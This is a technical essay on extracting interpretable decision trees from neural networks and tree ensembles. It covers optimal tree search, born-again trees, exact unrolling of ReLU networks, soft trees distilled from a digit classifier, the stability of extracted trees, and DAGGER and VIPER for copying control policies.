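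On TREPAN's heart task, C4.5 trailed the network by 13.5 points. This is a difficult case for Rudin's view, because medical measurements are structured data. But Craven and Shavlik let their procedure choose networks with no hidden units, which are essentially logistic regression, and Rudin counts logistic regression among the simpler classifiers. The gap may therefore have more to do with how C4.5 builds trees than with a need for a complicated model.

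### Searching for the best possible tree

An optimal tree learner searches for the tree f that minimises

(share of training examples that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves of f).

The constant λ is the penalty for each leaf, so at λ = 0.01 an extra leaf is justified only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

There are far too many trees to check one by one, so *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) uses *branch and bound*, which rules out whole families of trees at once. Suppose the best tree so far gets 10% of examples wrong with five leaves, for a score of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The search then reaches a partly built tree whose finished leaves get 8% of all examples wrong, and which will have at least eight leaves when complete. Its final score can't be lower than 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, so the search discards it and every tree that could grow from it. When nothing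 is left to check, the best tree found is provably optimal on the training data. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) adds dynamic programming, which saves the solution for each group of examples and reuses it when the same group appears again.

A tree that is optimal on the training data won't necessarily predict new data better, and earlier studies disagreed about whether optimality helps. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) finds that optimal trees are on average both smaller and more accurate than greedy ones if users tune settings such as the size penalty. It finds no support for the common suspicions that optimal trees overfit more easily and that their advantage shrinks as the data grow.

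Computing time is still an obstacle. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) notes that finding deep trees with few leaves can be infeasible with existing methods and offers faster algorithms that do not guarantee an exact optimum.

### Teachers that guide the search

*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, including Rudin, 2021) describes a way to speed up the search by bringing back a teacher. The teacher is a boosted ensemble, a collection of small trees whose weighted votes give the answer. The search still fits the final tree to the correct labels, and uses the ensemble only to decide where to look.

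Reducing the number of cut-offs gives the biggest saving. Optimal tree learners usually need yes-or-no features, so they turn each measurement into a question for each possible cut-off. The nine features in a Dutch data set on reoffending become 53,890 questions. McTavish and colleagues keep only the cut-offs that the ensemble uses, remove the least important one, retrain the ensemble, and repeat until its training accuracy drops.

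The second saving comes from the ensemble's errors. If the ensemble gets 12 of the examples at some node wrong, the search assumes that no subtree will do better, and stops working on that node once it finds one that does as well after allowing for the size penalty. If the assumption is false, the final tree's score can be worse than the optimum, but by at most the share of training examples that the ensemble gets wrong and the optimal tree gets right.

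With a depth limit of five, searches without the guessed cut-offs hit the 30-minute time limit or ran out of memory, while the guided searches were orders of magnitude faster. On the COMPAS data, one guided search took half a second to find a seven-leaf tree with 68.9% test accuracy, and another took 35 seconds to find a nine-leaf tree with 69.6%. The trees often matched the ensemble's accuracy and sometimes exceeded it. They were more accurate than CART's trees at almost every size, but they lose accuracy when the teacher model is poor.

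This is good evidence against using C4.5 or CART as the only alternative to extraction. It doesn't settle the matter for TREPAN, since McTavish and colleagues didn't compare their trees with any extracted from a neural network. Better search also solves a different problem from extra labelled inputs, because an optimal learner trained on 273 patients still has no other data. TREPAN chooses its tests greedily, as C4.5 and CART do, so its advantage over ID2-of-3 must come mainly from the network's labels and the generated inputs.

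A teacher can also help by changing which examples a small tree learns from. In *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, Ghose (2019) first trains a powerful model, then uses its uncertainty about each training example to decide how often that example appears in the small tree's training sample. The method tunes this sampling to maximize the small tree's accuracy, so the tree doesn't have to imitate the teacher. Most of Ghose's teachers are ensembles of trees, but in one application a recurrent network improves the accuracy of a decision tree that classifies sequences using short runs of characters.

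## Born-again trees and other exact copies

TREPAN's trees disagreed with their networks on a few percent of cases or more. A student can also match its teacher on every possible input, but the exact copy may be enormous. The clearest measurements of how large exact copies get come from born-again trees, which copy ensembles of decision trees rather than neural networks. A typical teacher is a random forest, a collection of trees that each learn from a different random sample of the data and then vote on the answer. You can read any one of the trees, but it's hard to work out the combined prediction of ten.

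In their 1996 technical report *Born Again Trees*, Breiman and Shang proposed turning an ensemble into a single tree. The method uses the ensemble to label artificial inputs, then grows a tree whose accuracy on those inputs is close to the ensemble's, according to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi, 2024). TREPAN does much the same with a network. The tree can grow too large to read, and it may not match the ensemble on other inputs.

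### The smallest tree that equals a forest

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that needs no sample. It finds the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the forest on every possible input.

This is possible because a forest contains only finitely many cut-offs. Take an invented forest of three trees with one question each: "x > 2", "x > 5" and "y > 3". The forest answers "true" when at least two of them do. The cut-offs divide x into three ranges and y into two, which gives a grid of six cells. Moving an input around inside a cell changes none of the three votes, so each cell has a single answer:

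| | x ≤ 2 | 2 < x ≤ 5 | x > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y > 3 | false | true | true |
| y ≤ 3 | false | false | true |

The task is now to cut this grid into blocks with a uniform answer, using as small a tree as possible. Let B be any rectangular box of cells. If all its cells have the same answer, a single leaf is enough and depth(B) = 0. Otherwise the tree has to cut B into two smaller boxes, B1 and B2, and

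depth(B) = 1 + the minimum, over all possible cuts, of max(depth(B1), depth(B2)).

The algorithm can minimize leaves instead by setting leaves(B) = 1 for a uniform box and, for any other box, taking the minimum of leaves(B1) + leaves(B2) over all splits into B1 and B2. It also uses dynamic programming, so it solves each box only once.

In the example, cutting first at x = 5 gives a tree of depth 3. Everything to the right of the cut is "true", but the remaining four cells need two more levels. Cutting first at y = 3 gives a tree of depth 2 with four leaves, because each row then needs only one more cut, at x = 2 or x = 5. A greedy learner could easily miss this smaller tree because the cut at y = 3 doesn't settle either side immediately, but the recursion can't miss it because it compares every cut.

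The number of boxes makes the problem difficult. A feature with nine cut-offs has ten ranges, and a box can cover any of 55 runs of neighbouring ranges. With ten such features there are 55^10 boxes, or about 250 million billion. Vidal and colleagues use bounds to skip many of them, but the running time still grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. They also offer a faster heuristic, which always produces an exact copy but not necessarily the smallest one.

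No algorithm is likely to find the smallest tree quickly in every case, because Vidal and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three conditions each. They represent each of m clauses as a small tree that outputs "true" when the clause holds, and add m − 1 trees that always output "false". By majority vote, the forest then outputs "true" only if all m clauses hold. If no assignment satisfies them, the forest always outputs "false", and the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf. An algorithm that always found the smallest tree quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

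A single tree that copies a forest exactly never needs to be deeper than the sum of the depths of the forest's trees. You can build one by putting the second tree under every leaf of the first, the third under every leaf of the result, and so on, then labelling each final leaf with the winner of the vote. Some forests need this full depth. If 21 trees each test a different yes-or-no input, for example, the first 20 votes may split evenly, and the last input then determines the result.

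### What the exact copies look like

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, using forests of ten trees, each with a maximum depth of 3. The table shows the number of leaves, averaged over ten splits of the data. The pruned trees are pruned versions of the minimum-depth trees.

| Dataset | Forest, all ten trees | One tree, minimum depth | One tree, fewest leaves | Pruned tree | Accuracy of forest | Accuracy of pruned tree |
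|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Seeds (wheat varieties) | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 | 79.0% | 79.0% |
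| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 | 80.4% | 80.3% |

The exact trees have the same accuracy as the forest by construction, so they don't have a separate accuracy column. Their size varies enormously. When the algorithm minimizes leaves, the single tree is smaller than the forest on three of the datasets, and on HTRU2 a tree with twelve leaves reproduces a forest of ten trees. On breast cancer, the same kind of forest becomes a tree with 890 leaves, which is too large to be readable.

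Pruning works from the bottom of the tree upwards, removing any split that has no training examples on one side. This cuts the average number of leaves from 567 to 33 and lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The pruned tree is no longer an exact copy, but it still agrees with the forest on every training example, because each removed split had sent all its training examples the same way. The removed leaves, about 94% of the total, reproduced the forest's predictions in regions with no training examples. Di Teodoro and colleagues note that it is still unclear what these regions contribute to a forest's accuracy on new data.

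An exact copy needs so many extra leaves mostly because it must match the forest on every possible input. Those leaves are almost useless if the tree will replace the forest only on ordinary cases. They matter if someone wants to prove a property of the forest by proving it of the tree, or if unusual inputs are the main concern.

*Approximate Born Again tree ensembles* (Suknaic, 2021) drops the requirement that the tree copy the forest exactly. It fixes the tree's depth and maximizes the number of cells on which the tree and forest agree, weighting each cell by its volume or by its share of the training data. On 21 datasets, depth-6 trees built with the training-data weighting averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for the forests and 84.1% for trees that a standard greedy program learned directly from the data.

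The average accuracies make the lead over direct training look more reliable than it is. The extracted trees were more accurate on nine datasets, less accurate on eight and tied on four. More than half of their average lead comes from one dataset, Monks-1, where they scored 100% and the directly trained trees scored 83.4%. With a faster, approximate search, their average fell to 84.1%, the same as direct training. Suknaic started with 62 datasets and dropped 41 because at least one of his algorithms hit a 30-minute limit. On the remaining 21, the full search at depth 6 took up to 441 seconds, while direct training took less than a hundredth of a second.

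### Unrolling a neural network

Exact conversion also works for many neural networks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive, in which case the unit is "on", and zero otherwise. As long as the same units are on, the whole network computes one weighted sum of the inputs, because those units pass their sums along unchanged and the others contribute nothing. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning it divides the space of inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each.

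A tree can find the right region by testing one hidden unit at a time. To check whether a first-layer unit is on, it tests a weighted sum of the inputs. Once it has determined which first-layer units are on, it can test the second layer the same way, because each unit there is then a known weighted sum of the inputs. With n hidden units, every path has n tests and the tree has 2^n leaves, each holding one linear formula. Trees with weighted-sum tests are called oblique.

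Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, spells out this procedure and extends it to convolutional and recurrent networks. The basic idea is older. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, showed that M units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves, and Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, converted ReLU networks into equivalent trees. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence for networks with a single output unit and uses it to turn policies into programs. Aytekin claims to cover any network, but he notes that the tree needs infinitely many branches if the units use a smooth curve instead of straight segments.

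A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to unroll by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.

The first unit is on when x > 0 and the second when x < 0. Asking about both gives four leaves:

- both on: impossible, since x can't be positive and negative at once
- only the first on: f(x) = x − 1
- only the second on: f(x) = −x − 1
- both off: x = 0, so f(x) = −1

The first of the four leaves can be removed. The last can merge with either neighbour, because both neighbours' formulas give −1 at x = 0. Two leaves are enough to compute f.

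A tree built by following the network's units is correct, but not necessarily the smallest possible. Suppose the network is a classifier that outputs "true" when f(x) > 0. Each of the two leaves then needs one more test, "x > 1" on the positive side and "x < −1" on the other, so the tree again has four leaves. The two leaves next to zero both output "false", so a tree that tests "x > 1" and then "x < −1" gives the same outputs with only three leaves.

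Aytekin does the same with a network that he trained to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. It has four hidden units, so the full tree has 16 leaves. Only five remain after the redundant tests are removed (one path checks whether x < 0.32 after establishing that x < −1.16). They show exactly what the network learned, which is five straight lines that meet at x = −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1. Unlike x², the network's function is not symmetrical around zero. Near x = 0.11 it returns about −0.23, although no square is negative. For every x above 1 it returns 3.47x − 2.83, so at x = 10 it would return about 32 instead of 100.

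### Dropping the impossible branches

For a network of useful size, 2^n branches are too many to build. Aytekin points out that 64 units in the first layer already give 2^64 branches, about 18 billion billion. Most of those branches may be impossible, like the one with both units on, but a program that builds the full tree before removing them will never finish.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, check that some input can reach each branch before creating it. The tests leading to a node are linear inequalities, so a linear program can quickly determine whether any input satisfies them all. If the next hidden unit can only be on, or only be off, the tree doesn't split on it. Once the state of every hidden unit is known, the remaining splits compare the output units until the same action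 is chosen throughout the region.

Chang and colleagues prove that the number of nodes then grows only polynomially with the width of the hidden layers. The exponent is the catch. For a fixed number of actions, their bound is proportional to

(width of layer 1)^k × (width of layer 2)^k × … ,

with one factor for each hidden layer, where k is the number of inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 4. With four inputs and two hidden layers, it multiplies the bound by 256. An image with a thousand pixels would make k a thousand.

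The method was tested on two small control tasks. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, and in CartPole, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Each network took less than a minute to convert. The trees grew faster for CartPole, which has four inputs, than for MountainCar, which has two.

Chang and colleagues keep the network in control and use the tree to prove properties of it, which works because the copy is exact. With a method that works through a run a few steps at a time, using the tree made proofs up to 21 times faster for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for CartPole.

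Proving a property of a whole run at once remained hard even for a tree with three leaves. For a MountainCar network with a single hidden unit, the proof took more than 60,000 seconds when the run was longer than 38 steps. Using the equivalent tree raised that limit to 64 steps. For CartPole, neither the network nor the tree could be verified for more than 10 steps.

### Functions with no small tree

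Better algorithms can remove unnecessary nodes, but some functions have no small equivalent tree. For example, a forest of 21 trees, each testing a different yes-or-no input, has 42 leaves in total. A single tree that computes the same majority vote must keep testing inputs until 11 have the same value, so it needs 705,432 leaves. *Comparison of Random Forests, BDD, and Neural Networks* proves more generally that for some forests of n trees, an equivalent single tree needs on the order of 2^n/√n nodes.

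Parity is an even worse case. The parity of n true-or-false inputs is "true" when an odd number of them are true. Changing any one input always changes the answer, so an exact tree must test all n inputs before reaching a leaf. Every path therefore has n tests, and the tree has 2^n leaves. For 20 inputs, that is 1,048,576 leaves, whatever method produces the tree.

A ReLU network can compute the same function with 20 hidden units. Let s be the number of true inputs. The expression

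s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3) + …

equals 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd. This network is compact, and so is its oblique tree. Tests such as "s > 10" narrow down the count directly, and 21 leaves are enough, one for each possible value of s. The vote among 21 inputs is easier still, since a single m-of-n test, "at least 11 of these 21", replaces all 705,432 leaves. A lower bound on size always depends on which tests the tree may use.

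Deep networks can defeat oblique trees as well. Take one input x between 0 and 1, and a layer of two units that computes

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The result rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its graph has two straight pieces. Feeding it into a second layer of the same kind gives two peaks and four pieces, and each further layer doubles the number of pieces. After 20 layers, the network has 40 hidden units and more than a million pieces. With only one input, a weighted-sum test is a cut-off on x, so each leaf covers a single interval. An exact tree with one linear formula per leaf therefore needs more than a million leaves, while a program needs only a loop that applies the layer function g twenty times.

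## Soft decision trees distilled from an image classifier

An exact copy of a network is as large as the network's function requires. The alternative is to fix the size of an oblique tree in advance and fit its weighted sums to match the network as closely as possible. Frosst and Hinton (2017) did this with a network that recognises handwritten digits, in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. "Distilling" is the usual word for training one model on another's outputs. They meant the tree to replace the network, because the tree is often much faster and people can follow the path to each answer.

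### How a soft tree works

Training in small steps doesn't suit yes-or-no tests, because a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing and occasionally flips the answer. A soft tree replaces each test with a probability. At inner node i, the probability of going right is

p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i·x + b_i)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the list of pixel values, w_i holds one weight per pixel (the "filter"), b_i is a constant, and β is a multiplier that moves the probability closer to 0 or 1 as it increases. If the sum in brackets is 1, the probability is 0.73 with β = 1 and 0.99 with β = 5.

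Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, such as 90% for "3" and 10% for "8". The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. If the top node sends an image right with probability 0.9 and the next node does so with probability 0.7, the image reaches the leaf at the end of that path with probability 0.63. The tree outputs the class probabilities at the most probable leaf. Averaging over all leaves is slightly more accurate, but then every node contributes to every prediction.

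Frosst and Hinton choose the depth first, then adjust all the filters and leaves together by gradient descent, the small-step method that also trains networks. For one image, the quantity to minimize is

loss(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) · Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓk,

where P_ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ, Q_ℓk is the probability that leaf ℓ gives to class k, and T_k is the target for class k. (The formula in the paper has an extra logarithm, probably by mistake, since it would apply to a negative number.) Training can reduce the loss by steering the image towards leaves that fit its target or by changing the leaves.

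### What the network's probabilities add

The tree's training targets are a mixture of the true labels and the network's output probabilities. A true label records only that an image is a 3. The network might give that image 90% for "3", 9% for "8" and 1% for everything else. For another image of a 3, the 9% might go to "5" instead. These smaller probabilities show which other digits the image resembles and how ambiguous it is.

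The extra information helps with the shortage of data at a tree's lower nodes, which TREPAN dealt with by generating new inputs. A tree of depth 8 has 256 leaves, so the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, average about 234 per leaf. Frosst and Hinton say that unlabelled or generated images could also help, but their method can extract more information from the existing ones. A network this accurate presumably labels nearly all its training images correctly, so its top predictions alone would have added almost nothing to the existing labels, and most of the benefit must come from the probabilities it gives the other digits.

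Frosst and Hinton say little about why this works, but there are several theories. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) lists some for students that are themselves neural networks. One is that distillation favours solutions whose error hardly changes when the weights change slightly. For linear models, Phuong and Lampert proved that a student trained on a teacher's probabilities can have a much lower error than one trained on the same small dataset without a teacher.

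### Keeping both branches in use

During training, a node can end up sending almost every image the same way. The curve σ is nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the weights have almost no effect and the node stays stuck. With β = 1, the slope of σ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

Frosst and Hinton therefore penalise unbalanced nodes. For each node they compute α, the average probability of going right among the images that reach it, and add

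−λ(0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α))

to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, an even split costs 0.69 and a 99-to-1 split costs 2.31. Further down the tree, an uneven split may be correct, for example at a node that receives many 3s and few 8s, so they halve the penalty at each level. They also average α over more training batches at deeper nodes, because few images from any one batch get that far. Accuracy was much better with both adjustments.

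### Accuracy on three tasks

The table shows test accuracy. The Connect4 task is to predict the outcome of a game from a board position. The Letter task is to identify a capital letter from simple numerical measurements of its shape, with a group of networks as the teacher.

| Task | Depth of tree | Network | Tree trained directly | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8 | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
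| Connect4 | 8 | not reported | 78.63% | 80.60% |
| Letter | 9 | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% |

Distillation adds two to three percentage points of accuracy on each dataset. That closes about half of the gap between the directly trained tree and the network on MNIST, but only about a sixth on Letter. Even on MNIST, the distilled tree makes about four times as many errors as the network. Of the 10,000 test images, the network misclassifies 79, the distilled tree 324 and the directly trained tree 555.

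Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but the accuracies bound it. On digits, the tree and the network disagree on at least 99.21 − 96.76 = 2.45% of images, and on at most 0.79 + 3.24 = 4.03%, because they agree whenever both are right. Fidelity is therefore between 95.97% and 97.55%. The same calculation for Letter gives 76.9% to 85.1%, which is poor for a copy.

The directly trained trees in the table are also soft trees, so the comparison shows how much a soft tree gains from training on the network's probabilities. It doesn't show that distillation beats every other way of learning a tree from the data. The only outside comparison is on Connect4, where earlier oblique trees trained by gradient descent had reached 76.50% at depth 8 and 77.45% at depth 20. The paper also doesn't report how much accuracy varies between training runs.

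### Can anyone read it?

Each inner node has a filter with one weight for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. The depth-8 tree has 255 inner nodes, so its filters contain about 200,000 weights. A single prediction depends on eight filters, whose 6,272 weights are unreadable as a list of numbers.

Frosst and Hinton answer that people can look at a filter as a picture. In their digit tree, one node near the bottom only has to separate 3s from 8s. Its filter is easy to understand because it checks for ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect4 tree, the top filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, and they count this as something learned about the game.

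The digit tree in the picture has a depth of 4 and 15 filters, while the one that scored 96.76% has 255 filters. Filters near the top must separate whole groups of digits, so they are unlikely to have a simple meaning. Reading filters as images also requires inputs that form a picture, which the measurements in Letter don't. Frosst and Hinton didn't test whether people can use the filters to predict what the tree will do.

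Another difficulty is that, with soft decisions, the most probable leaf can hold less than half of the probability. If all eight nodes on a path favour it with a probability of 0.9, its leaf has a probability of only 0.9^8 = 0.43. The path to the most probable leaf can even take the less probable branch at the top node. Suppose the top node gives 0.55 to the right and 0.45 to the left. If the next node on the right splits evenly and the next node on the left gives 0.95 to one leaf, the best leaf on the right has a probability of 0.28 and the best on the left has 0.43, so the tree's answer comes from the left.

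Frosst and Hinton's trees also have a fixed depth. *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019) describes a related design, the adaptive neural tree, which can grow to any depth. However, it is harder to interpret because it learns new features at each node and branch, as a network does in its hidden layers.

### Different samples, different trees

The shape of an extracted tree can depend partly on chance. This matters little if the tree only replaces its teacher, but if people also want to learn about the teacher from the tree, a second extraction should give the same tree. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) draws this distinction and measures how much extracted trees vary. Its students are ordinary trees with hard tests and its teachers are random forests, although its method of choosing tests works with any teacher.

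When two tests at a node score almost equally well, the sample decides which one wins, and everything below the node changes with it. Zhou and colleagues generate inputs by adding noise to real ones, label them with the forest, and estimate the chance that a fresh sample would put a different test first. Let d be the gap between two tests' scores and v the variance that determines how much the gap fluctuates between samples. The number of inputs n must satisfy

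n > 2z²v/d²,

where z depends on the acceptable risk and is 1.28 for a risk of 10%. If v is 0.09, a gap of 0.01 takes about 3,000 inputs and a gap of 0.001 about 300,000. With several rival tests, the method adds up the risks and keeps generating inputs until the total is low enough or it reaches a cap.

For each of eight datasets, Zhou and colleagues extracted a tree from a single forest 100 times. With a fixed sample nine times the size of the training data, they got 100 different trees on five datasets and at least 70 on the other three. With up to 500,000 inputs per node, they got between 4 and 41 different trees per dataset. The most common tree appeared 86 times for a depression questionnaire but only 13 times for a dataset about cars.

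The stable trees matched the forests on roughly 80% of cases or more, but this was not significantly different from the results for the unstable trees or for trees trained directly on the data. Many different trees seem to copy a forest about equally well, so instability may not reduce a replacement's average performance. It can still change the predictions for individual cases, because two trees that each match the forest on 80% of cases may disagree with each other on up to 40%.

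The tree extracted for the depression questionnaire is a useful replacement for the forest. A patient answers at most five of the 88 questions, and the tree's predictions match the forest's about 90% of the time. The data cover only 836 people, but choosing a single test in the tree could take 500,000 generated examples.

In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) extended the idea to other kinds of student by comparing whole candidate models instead of single tests. They counted two trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same places. For trees of depth 3, raising the sample from 1,000 inputs to as many as 100,000 increased the share of the most common tree from 44% to 100% on mammography data and from 11% to 94% on breast-cancer data. Small samples could also favour the wrong student. On the mammography data, the most common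 rule list with 1,000 inputs appeared 21 times out of 100, but only once with larger samples. The same list with its first two rules swapped went from 19 appearances to 94.

Both studies keep the teacher fixed, so they don't measure how much retraining the teacher would change the trees. Neither covers soft trees, whose filters may also depend on their random initial weights.

### Recovering a tree from hidden units

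A large sample makes it easier to choose between candidate trees, but an algorithm still has to find good candidates. Boix-Adserà studies when an algorithm can do this efficiently. He counts a distillation as successful if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student disagrees with the teacher on at most a fraction ε of inputs, which means a fidelity of at least 1 − ε.

The number of inputs is often not the obstacle. If students can match the teacher arbitrarily closely, a number proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is provably enough, however complicated the teacher is. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, log(1/δ)/ε is about 300. If even the best student is imperfect, the number can grow with 1/ε², as it does when two tests have almost the same score.

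Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard. Extracting a tree from a network by queries alone is also NP-hard, even if the network computes a small tree exactly. Boix-Adserà avoids this difficulty by examining the network's hidden units and making an assumption about them.

Suppose that a network with true-or-false inputs computes the same function as some small tree. Each partial path from the top of that tree is a condition, such as "x3 and not x7". The assumption is that for every such condition, some weighted sum of the hidden units' activities equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, without needing very large weights. Put plainly, anyone who knew the right weights could read off each intermediate step of the tree from the hidden units by simple addition. This is a version of the *linear representation hypothesis*. The algorithm uses it as follows:

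1. List all single conditions. With 100 inputs there are 200, from "x1" and "not x1" to "not x100".
2. For each condition, try to fit a weighted sum of the hidden units that reproduces it. Keep the condition if the fit is good.
3. Extend each surviving condition by one more input and test again, until the conditions are as long as the tree is deep.
4. Using only the tested conditions as paths, build the tree that agrees with the network most often. Dynamic programming makes this fast.

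The search stays manageable because hidden units with limited activity and weights can represent only so many of these conditions. Boix-Adserà proves that the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of hidden units, the size of the tree and 2^depth, among other quantities. The 2^depth factor disappears if all inputs are equally likely. Because the bound depends on the size of the tree, the algorithm does not help with functions such as parity, which have no small ordinary tree.

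He tested it on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 true-or-false inputs, using five trees at each depth from 2 to 5. In step 2, he kept a fixed number of the best-fitting conditions at each level instead of applying a strict cut-off. When he kept 200, the extracted trees were correct on 100% of inputs, to the nearest percent, for all trees up to depth 4. At depth 5, he needed to keep 1,000 to get four trees to 100% and the fifth to 97%. That took about 540,000 fits, or 0.02% of the 2.5 billion possible conditions. When he kept only ten, accuracy at depth 5 fell to between 69% and 81%.

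These results support the assumption for networks that learned from a small tree, where a small tree was certain to exist. For other networks the evidence is less direct. Boix-Adserà cites many studies that found linear representations of particular features, including the sentiment of a text and whether a statement is true. But the theorem requires every step of the tree to be present in the hidden units, not just a few features. It also requires the network to compute a small tree, which isn't guaranteed for a digit classifier.

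Boix-Adserà leaves tests on realistic data to future work. He thinks decision trees are almost certainly not enough to replace a large language model, because such models memorize more information than a tree of limited size can hold. He suggests a large memory combined with a small program as one alternative.

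## VIPER: a decision tree that imitates a game-playing network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) present VIPER, a method for turning a network's policy into a decision tree, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Unlike a copied classifier, a copied policy can drift into states that its teacher never visited, so VIPER trains the tree on the states the tree itself reaches, giving priority to those where a wrong action has serious consequences. They chose trees mainly because it is easier to prove things about them than about networks, although trees are harder to train on control tasks.

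### How small errors grow

The simplest way to copy a policy is *behaviour cloning*: run the teacher, record the states and its actions, and fit a student to the records as if they were labelled cases. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how badly this can go. Let T be the number of steps in a run, with at most one point of reward at stake in each, and let ε be the share of the teacher's states in which the student chooses a different action. Then

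teacher's return − student's return ≤ T² × ε.

The chance that the student ever chooses a different action from the teacher during a run is at most T × ε, and one such departure can spoil at most T steps. Multiplying the two gives the limit of T² × ε.

A pole-balancing task might last 200 steps and give one point for each step the pole stays up. If the student matches the teacher in 99.9% of the teacher's states and any wrong push drops the pole, the student collects 181 points on average and loses 19. Over 400 steps it loses about 70, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each wrong push lost only one point, the average loss would be 0.2 points over 200 steps and 0.4 over 400.

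Ross and colleagues saw the same problem in two video games. In a kart race, they trained a program to copy a human driver's steering, and recording more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track. The laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Mario game, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The student often got stuck against an obstacle because its training data contained no such situation.

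Later theory gives better guarantees for behaviour cloning in some cases. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the lost return grows at most in proportion to T if the training loss is suitable and the teacher always acts the same way in the same state. But they assume that the student can represent the teacher exactly, which a small tree usually can't. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors compound more mildly when the policy picks from a list, such as "left" or "right", than when it sets a continuous quantity such as a force. In continuous control, they can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

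### DAGGER: labels for the student's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAGGER, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Run the teacher and record the states and its actions.
2. Fit a student to the records.
3. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
4. Look up what the teacher would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the records.
5. Fit a new student to all the records so far, and go back to step 3.

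After a fixed number of rounds, DAGGER returns the student that performed best in validation. Step 4 is laborious for a human teacher, who has to label thousands of situations after the fact, but a neural network can do it in moments. This makes DAGGER well suited to extraction.

In the kart race, DAGGER's student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. An earlier method that also collects data over several rounds still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, DAGGER's student covered about 3,000 units per stage, and the average stage is a little over 4,200 units long.

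With enough rounds, DAGGER guarantees that the lost return is at most

u × T × ε, plus a constant,

where ε is now the error rate on the states that the student visits. The number u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 200, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the first term is 0.4 points. But if one wrong push can drop the pole for good, u can be as high as 200, and the limit is back at 40. When nobody can recover from a mistake, it doesn't help to know what the teacher would do next. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, being able to query the teacher gives no advantage over behaviour cloning.

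### What a wrong action costs

DAGGER counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. A small tree has to disagree with a large network somewhere, so Bastani and colleagues try to put the disagreements where they do little harm. They use two functions to measure the harm:

- V(s) is the average return from state s to the end of the run if the teacher chooses every action.
- Q(s, a) is the average return if the first action is a and the teacher chooses all the later ones.

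Writing R(s) for the reward in state s, and P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′,

Q(s, a) = R(s) + Σ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. V(s) is the same expression with the teacher's own action in place of a. (Both functions also depend on how many steps remain, which the notation here leaves out.) Some reinforcement-learning methods train a network to estimate Q in the first place, so the teacher supplies these numbers at no extra cost.

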